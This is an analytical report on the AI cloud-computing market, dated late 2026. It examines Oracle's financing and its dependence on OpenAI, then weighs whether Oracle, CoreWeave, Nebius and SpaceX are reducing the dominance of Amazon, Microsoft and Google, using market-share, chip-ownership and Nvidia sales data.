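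Oracle's steepest forecast growth is still to come. In October 2025 it forecast cloud infrastructure revenue of $34 billion in fiscal 2027, $77 billion in fiscal 2028 and $166 billion in fiscal 2030. After earning $7.4 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, it needs to average almost $9 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach $34 billion, which looks achievable. Revenue would then have to more than double in a year to meet the fiscal 2028 forecast.

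Whether it can do so depends largely on construction. Brad Sills, an analyst at Bank of America, said in Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025) that the main question was how quickly Oracle could supply data centers, given shortages of land, buildings, energy and GPUs. Oracle has since sped up, delivering 850 megawatts in the quarter to August 2026, almost three times the previous quarter's total. At that pace, 4.5 gigawatts would take about 16 months if every new site went to OpenAI, but Oracle has other customers waiting too.

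As of December 5, 2026, Oracle had not published results for the quarter that ended November 30. It had forecast that cloud revenue would grow 65–71% from a year earlier, to between $13.2 billion and $13.7 billion.

### Paying for the buildout

Oracle says it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling shares in fiscal 2026. It planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027 and had sold $20 billion of new shares by the end of August. At its investor day on October 28, 2026, it said it would limit further fundraising to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). It raised that amount in November by selling debt and shares, bringing the total it has raised since June 2025 to about $88 billion.

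Customers provide a growing share of the money. Some prepay for their GPUs, as CoreWeave's customers do. Others buy the chips themselves and give them to Oracle, which supplies the building, power and network and runs the machines. Oracle calls this "bring your own hardware". By June 2026, the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion.

In the quarter to August 2026, customer prepayments of roughly $10.5 billion reduced Oracle's own capital spending from $28.45 billion to $17.97 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was still negative by about $5.4 billion. Without the prepayments, the shortfall would have been nearly $16 billion.

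Oracle began reporting large numbers of such contracts in March 2026, well after it signed the $300 billion deal with OpenAI. The newer contracts limit how much more Oracle has to borrow, but they probably do little to reduce the cost of the OpenAI sites.

Suppliers also help through vendor financing, which lets Oracle pay for equipment over time. Oracle doesn't have to raise the cash immediately, but it still owes the money. On November 20 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding" it needed for the OpenAI contract, including vendor financing. It called talks with suppliers about further arrangements optional and said in advance that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Oracle did not identify those reports, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

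The claim rests on Oracle's forecasts as well as on money it already has. Oracle expects negative free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, then more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and net debt to fall below 3.5 times adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in fiscal 2029, according to 信報財經新聞's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*. A long construction delay would disrupt this schedule, because Oracle would have spent the money but could not yet charge for the computing.

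Investors welcomed the limit on fundraising, and Oracle's shares rose by more than 12% that day to about $148, still far below their October 2025 price of $291. Oracle's revenue target for fiscal 2030 was about $225 billion on both dates, but investors had become much less confident that Oracle would reach it or that shareholders would profit if it did.

### Dependence on OpenAI

The main objection to Oracle's plan is that it depends too much on one customer, OpenAI. The analyst Rebecca Wettemann raised this concern in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*). In October 2025, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of Oracle's $500 billion backlog, according to Barchart's *How to react to Oracle's growth forecast*. Oracle does not publish OpenAI's share of the current $664 billion backlog, but it would be 45–50% if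 OpenAI has signed nothing more since then and Oracle has earned little of the money so far.

OpenAI cannot meet these commitments from its current income. The contract averages $60 billion a year, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion in October 2026, according to Mark, who rejected a $70 billion figure then circulating among investors. Even $70 billion would leave little for salaries, research and other suppliers once OpenAI had paid Oracle. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, and the Oracle contract alone would account for around half of that.

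OpenAI's payments grow as Oracle opens sites, so it does not have to pay $60 billion immediately. Its revenue has also been growing very quickly and it can raise money from investors, so it can probably afford the first years of the contract. Paying for the later years will require either several more years of rapid growth or investors willing to cover large losses.

Oracle replies that it has many other customers. In October 2025 it announced $65 billion of new commitments, signed within 30 days. They came from four customers, including Meta, and co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that "none of those customers are OpenAI", according to Parameter's *Oracle ORCL stock 65 billion cloud commitment surge includes Meta deal*. This fairly answers the claim that only OpenAI wants Oracle's computing. But the commitments were worth less than a quarter of the OpenAI contract, so losing OpenAI would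 still leave a very large gap.

Oracle's stronger argument is that it could rent the capacity to someone else. It reported using 97.9% of its GPUs in the quarter to August 2026. Customers who renewed or took over expiring GPU contracts paid 20% more than under the old ones, although most of those chips were at least four years old. OpenAI's price seems to be well below current rates, so Oracle might earn more from a replacement customer.

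As with CoreWeave's older chips, this depends on the shortage lasting. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell, which is also when Oracle would find it hardest to rent several gigawatts to other customers. The "fully funded" announcement does not address this risk because it concerns only Oracle's ability to build the data centers.

Even financially strong customers can leave. Microsoft decided not to renew a contract to rent AI capacity from Oracle and has been switching that capacity off in recent months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle can probably rent the capacity to another customer at today's prices.

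The OpenAI contract will be much harder to replace when it ends in the early 2030s. Oracle's data center leases last far longer than the contract. In December 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of commitments for leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI does not renew, Oracle will owe rent on many of those buildings for another decade or more.

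## Are the challengers reducing concentration? Revenue, ownership and purchases

Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius have multiplied their sales since 2023, but AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have also grown quickly, from a much larger base. The challengers make the industry less concentrated only if they take share from the big three. No reliable public figure exists for each company's share of AI computing alone, so this section uses cloud revenue, ownership of AI chips and purchases from Nvidia as substitutes.

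### Cloud revenue

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates how much businesses worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure each quarter. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the big three's share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in the third quarter of 2025. Oracle and the neoclouds also gained share, while IBM, Alibaba and many small providers lost it. The challengers' early growth therefore came mostly at the expense of other minor suppliers.

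The big three's combined market share fell slightly in 2026. In the third quarter, their rounded shares added up to 61%, and cloud spending was $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Spending in the second quarter was more than $143 billion (Synergy Research Group, *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*, 2026).

| Share of cloud infrastructure spending | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
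|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Sum of the three rounded shares | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Oracle | 3% | not given | 4% |
| SpaceX | not given | not given | 3% |
| CoreWeave | not given | not given | 2% |

Rounding makes the size of the decline uncertain. Synergy's own total for the third quarter of 2025 was 63%, although the rounded shares add up to 62%. The 61% for 2026 is also a sum of rounded shares, so the true figure could be anywhere from 59.5% to 62.5%. The big three's combined share therefore fell by between almost nothing and four percentage points over the year.

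Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results, which gives large companies extra weight. For the big three, the squares add up to 1,410 in 2025 (29² + 20² + 13²) and 1,293 in 2026 (26² + 19² + 16²). If all three had shrunk in proportion as their combined share fell from 62% to 61%, the sum would have fallen by only about 45 points. The other 72 points of the decline come from the three becoming more equal in size, chiefly because Google gained on Amazon. Most of the decline is therefore unrelated to neoclouds or Oracle.

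The challengers' gains are small relative to the whole market. CoreWeave and Nebius together earned 2.8% of spending in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1.4% a year earlier. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue accounted for a further 4% or slightly more.

However, the market Synergy measures is much wider than AI and includes many services that neoclouds barely sell. In the second quarter of 2026, spending on cloud services specific to generative AI grew by 165%, compared with 43% for the whole market. The challengers' share of AI spending must be higher than their share of all cloud spending, and the big three may have lost more market share in AI than the totals show.

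Synergy's separate figures for neoclouds don't settle whether the challengers are reducing concentration. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) put neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, including $9 billion in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave, which Synergy considers by far the largest neocloud, had revenue of only $5.1 billion that year. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that is true of revenue, those 16 companies together took in less than about $10 billion in 2025, which is under half of Synergy's total.

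The most likely explanation for the gap is that Synergy's total includes companies that don't mainly rent out GPUs. Synergy listed OpenAI among the leading neoclouds in 2025, and in 2026 it described OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a separate category alongside the neoclouds.

The forecasts have the same problem, and they change quickly. In October 2025 Synergy expected neocloud revenue of almost $180 billion in 2030. In April 2026 it forecast nearly $400 billion in 2031, with average growth of 58% a year, which implies roughly $250 billion for 2030. That is an increase of about 40% in six months, so the forecasts are a better guide to the industry's mood than to market shares in 2030.

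Revenue figures can also include the same computing twice. When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips and resells the capacity to an Azure customer, both companies record revenue. Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025, less than 1% of a year's cloud spending, so double counting can barely affect the big three's share.

### Ownership of AI chips

Epoch AI's estimates cover only AI chips, so they come closer to the question than cloud revenue does. Epoch AI builds them in several steps:

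1. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, mainly from sales figures and average prices.
2. It divides Nvidia's chips among the buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly attributed about half of its data-center revenue to its four or five largest customers, and analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the companies' capital expenditure.
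3. It credits Google with all TPUs and Amazon with all the AI chips Amazon designs, up to the end of 2025.
4. It converts everything to H100-equivalents and repeats the calculation with many plausible inputs, which gives a middle estimate and a range.

Epoch AI estimates from CoreWeave's reported electrical capacity that the company had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. As a check, it calculated that CoreWeave's working chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

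Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The group includes Oracle, a challenger, and Meta, which has no cloud division, so the increase is not strong evidence of growing concentration in the cloud market.

A rough calculation can separate Oracle's and Meta's shares from the five companies' total. Epoch AI estimates that the five own about 60% of all Nvidia computing capacity. Their share of total capacity is higher, at 71%, because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design. The two figures are consistent if Nvidia's chips provide about 70% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI attributes 7–8% of Nvidia's 2025 AI chip sales to Oracle and about 13% to Meta, which would give Oracle about 5% of total capacity and Meta about 9%, or slightly more with Meta's AMD chips.

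| Owner | Approximate share of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% (Epoch AI) |
| The same group without Oracle | 66% |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 56% |
| Oracle | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 3–4% |
| SpaceX | 2–3% |

All figures below the first row are approximations derived from Epoch AI's estimates. They are based on the assumption that the companies' purchases in 2025 are typical of everything they own. This assumption is tolerable because Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

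Counting Oracle as a challenger doesn't reverse the trend. Oracle bought perhaps 5% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and less before that, so its growth can account for only one to three of the eight points that the five companies gained. The other four very probably gained share too. Part of their increase may not be real, though, because Epoch AI has tracked TPUs only since 2023 and so may have underestimated Google's holdings in early 2024.

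The estimates also leave out who uses the chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily, so either could have been the larger user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Google owns a very large stock but keeps much of it for its own models, search and advertising, so its ownership overstates what it offers cloud customers.

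Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025 because its estimates for early 2026 were not final when it calculated these shares. Spending gives some idea of what has happened since. According to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026), the combined capital expenditures of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX were running at $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave and Nebius plan to spend about $65 billion between them in 2026. The $1 trillion includes Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but even without them the total would be far more than $65 billion.

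### Purchases from Nvidia

Nvidia's sales are the best evidence of who was adding chips in 2026. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion (56%) and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), which takes the split from the Nvidia finance chief's commentary on the results.

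Nvidia introduced this split in May 2026, CIO Dive reported. Nvidia defines its hyperscale group as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. That definition covers the big three, Meta and very probably Oracle, so chips that Oracle buys for OpenAI would count as hyperscaler purchases.

Nvidia also seems to have reclassified some customers since May. Its original series showed hyperscalers buying $30.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025. In November 2026 it reported that the latest $60.1 billion was 71% more than a year earlier, which implies $35.1 billion. Working backward from Nvidia's later growth rates in this way gives a more consistent series:

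| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers' share in the May 2026 series | Share based on later figures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | not covered | 55% |
| October 2026 | not covered | 56% |

On a consistent basis, hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales hardly changed between April and October 2026. Comparing the original 50% for April with the latest 56% would wrongly suggest a rapid rise. The share fell by four points between July 2025 and July 2026. It fell further over the year to October, from 69% to 56%, but October 2025 was an unusually high starting point.

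Neoclouds account for only part of the remaining $47.5 billion. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that the category also covered national AI projects and companies' own data centers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*). Together, CoreWeave and Nebius plan capital expenditure averaging about $16 billion a quarter in 2026. Even if all of it went to Nvidia, the two companies would account for only a third of the category.

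The dollar figures also understate how much computing capacity the hyperscalers add. Epoch AI cites research that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for the same servers, so their 56% of the spending buys roughly 57–59% of the chips. More importantly, Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Google received about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and some analysts expected more than 4 million in 2026.

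If those chips make up the same share of new capacity as they did of existing capacity at the end of 2025, hyperscalers added nearly 70% of all new AI computing in the latest quarter, almost exactly the share they already owned. On this rough estimate, concentration of ownership stopped rising in 2026 but did not fall much.

### The argument that new suppliers dilute the big three's power

Synergy's founder, Jeremy Duke, is among the strongest proponents of the view that neoclouds are changing the industry. In April 2026 he described "a deeper structural realignment". He argued that AI needs large numbers of chips working closely together, and that neoclouds design their data centers for this, while the established clouds designed theirs for many kinds of work. His argument helps explain why neoclouds exist, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to displace the big three, which now build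 large AI clusters too and have far more money.

Nvidia's executives make a similar case based on demand. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive, predicted that customers other than hyperscalers would "be larger over time", Gizmodo reported. Kress said in August that venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70% of such money goes on computing. Nvidia has an interest in persuading investors that it doesn't depend on a few buyers. Startups also spend much of their computing budget at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so more AI companies don't necessarily mean more business for neoclouds.

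The better evidence of falling concentration is that the largest AI developers now have more sources of computing power. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone and now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which has rented mostly from Amazon and Google, said in its stock market filing that it was developing its own data-center infrastructure, partly to reduce its dependence on cloud providers. It also ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them.

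Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic could receive about 600,000 TPUs in 2026, or 10–20% of the year's production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, these chips would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, considerably more than CoreWeave's stock at the end of 2025. This would reduce the hyperscalers' share of new capacity by a few percentage points. Anthropic would also depend less on renting computing capacity from Google, but no less on Google's chip designs.

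SpaceX became a supplier of AI computing after acquiring the AI developer xAI in 2026. The acquisition included two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. xAI built them to train and run its own Grok models, but SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

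Synergy put SpaceX's share at 3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, which would make it a bigger supplier than CoreWeave. SpaceX had never appeared in Synergy's top ten before, and the big three's share fell from 63% to 61% in the same quarter. One new supplier with a few very large customers can evidently move the market-wide figures in a single quarter. The shift could reverse if SpaceX decided it needed the chips for Grok.

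### The argument that they extend it

The opposing view is that many of the newcomers' chips still serve the established companies. When Microsoft resells neocloud capacity through Azure, as Epoch AI describes, the neocloud supplies the money, buildings and chips, while Microsoft keeps the customer and sets the price. Google's use of SpaceX capacity may work similarly, if Google is renting it for its cloud customers rather than for its own models.

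This argument is convincing for individual companies, especially CoreWeave in 2024 and 2025, but it changes estimates of global concentration very little. Even if every chip CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 had effectively belonged to Microsoft, the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have risen only from about 56% to 60%. The argument also applies less well to newer contracts, because much of CoreWeave's and Oracle's backlog comes from OpenAI and Meta, which are not among the big three. Meta's contracts with Nebius strengthen a very large technology company, but they don't give AWS, Azure or Google Cloud more control over who can rent a GPU.

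Dependence on Nvidia is more durable. Its newest systems, called Vera Rubin, were already running at CoreWeave, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud by November 2026, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). A customer who moves from Azure to CoreWeave changes provider but usually still uses Nvidia chips. Google's and Amazon's own chips are the main alternatives among the clouds. Growth at the neoclouds can therefore reduce concentration in the rental market while increasing it in the chip market.

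Nvidia also strongly influences which neoclouds can grow. Tunguz reported that it has agreed to lease $32 billion of capacity from neoclouds, more than Synergy's figure for the whole industry's 2025 revenue, though the leases presumably run for several years. Like Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, the leases matter mainly because they reassure lenders.

In November 2026 Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said Nvidia would be "selective in our support" and expected neoclouds to bring their own capital and buildings with power. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that tighter terms will push sales back toward Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are trying to replace Nvidia's chips. He notes that other customers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from 45% to 44% in the latest quarter.

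A one-point change in a single quarter is weak evidence, especially as sales to those customers still grew by 18%. But the mechanism is plausible, because hyperscalers can pay for chips out of their profits, while most neoclouds need help from lenders, customers or Nvidia. If money becomes harder to raise, the neoclouds will have to slow their purchases first.

John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts that "there will be consolidation". The effect on the big three's share would depend on who took over the failed companies' chips and power contracts. A merger between two neoclouds would leave it unchanged, but Microsoft, a large tenant, would have good reason to buy the sites it already uses.
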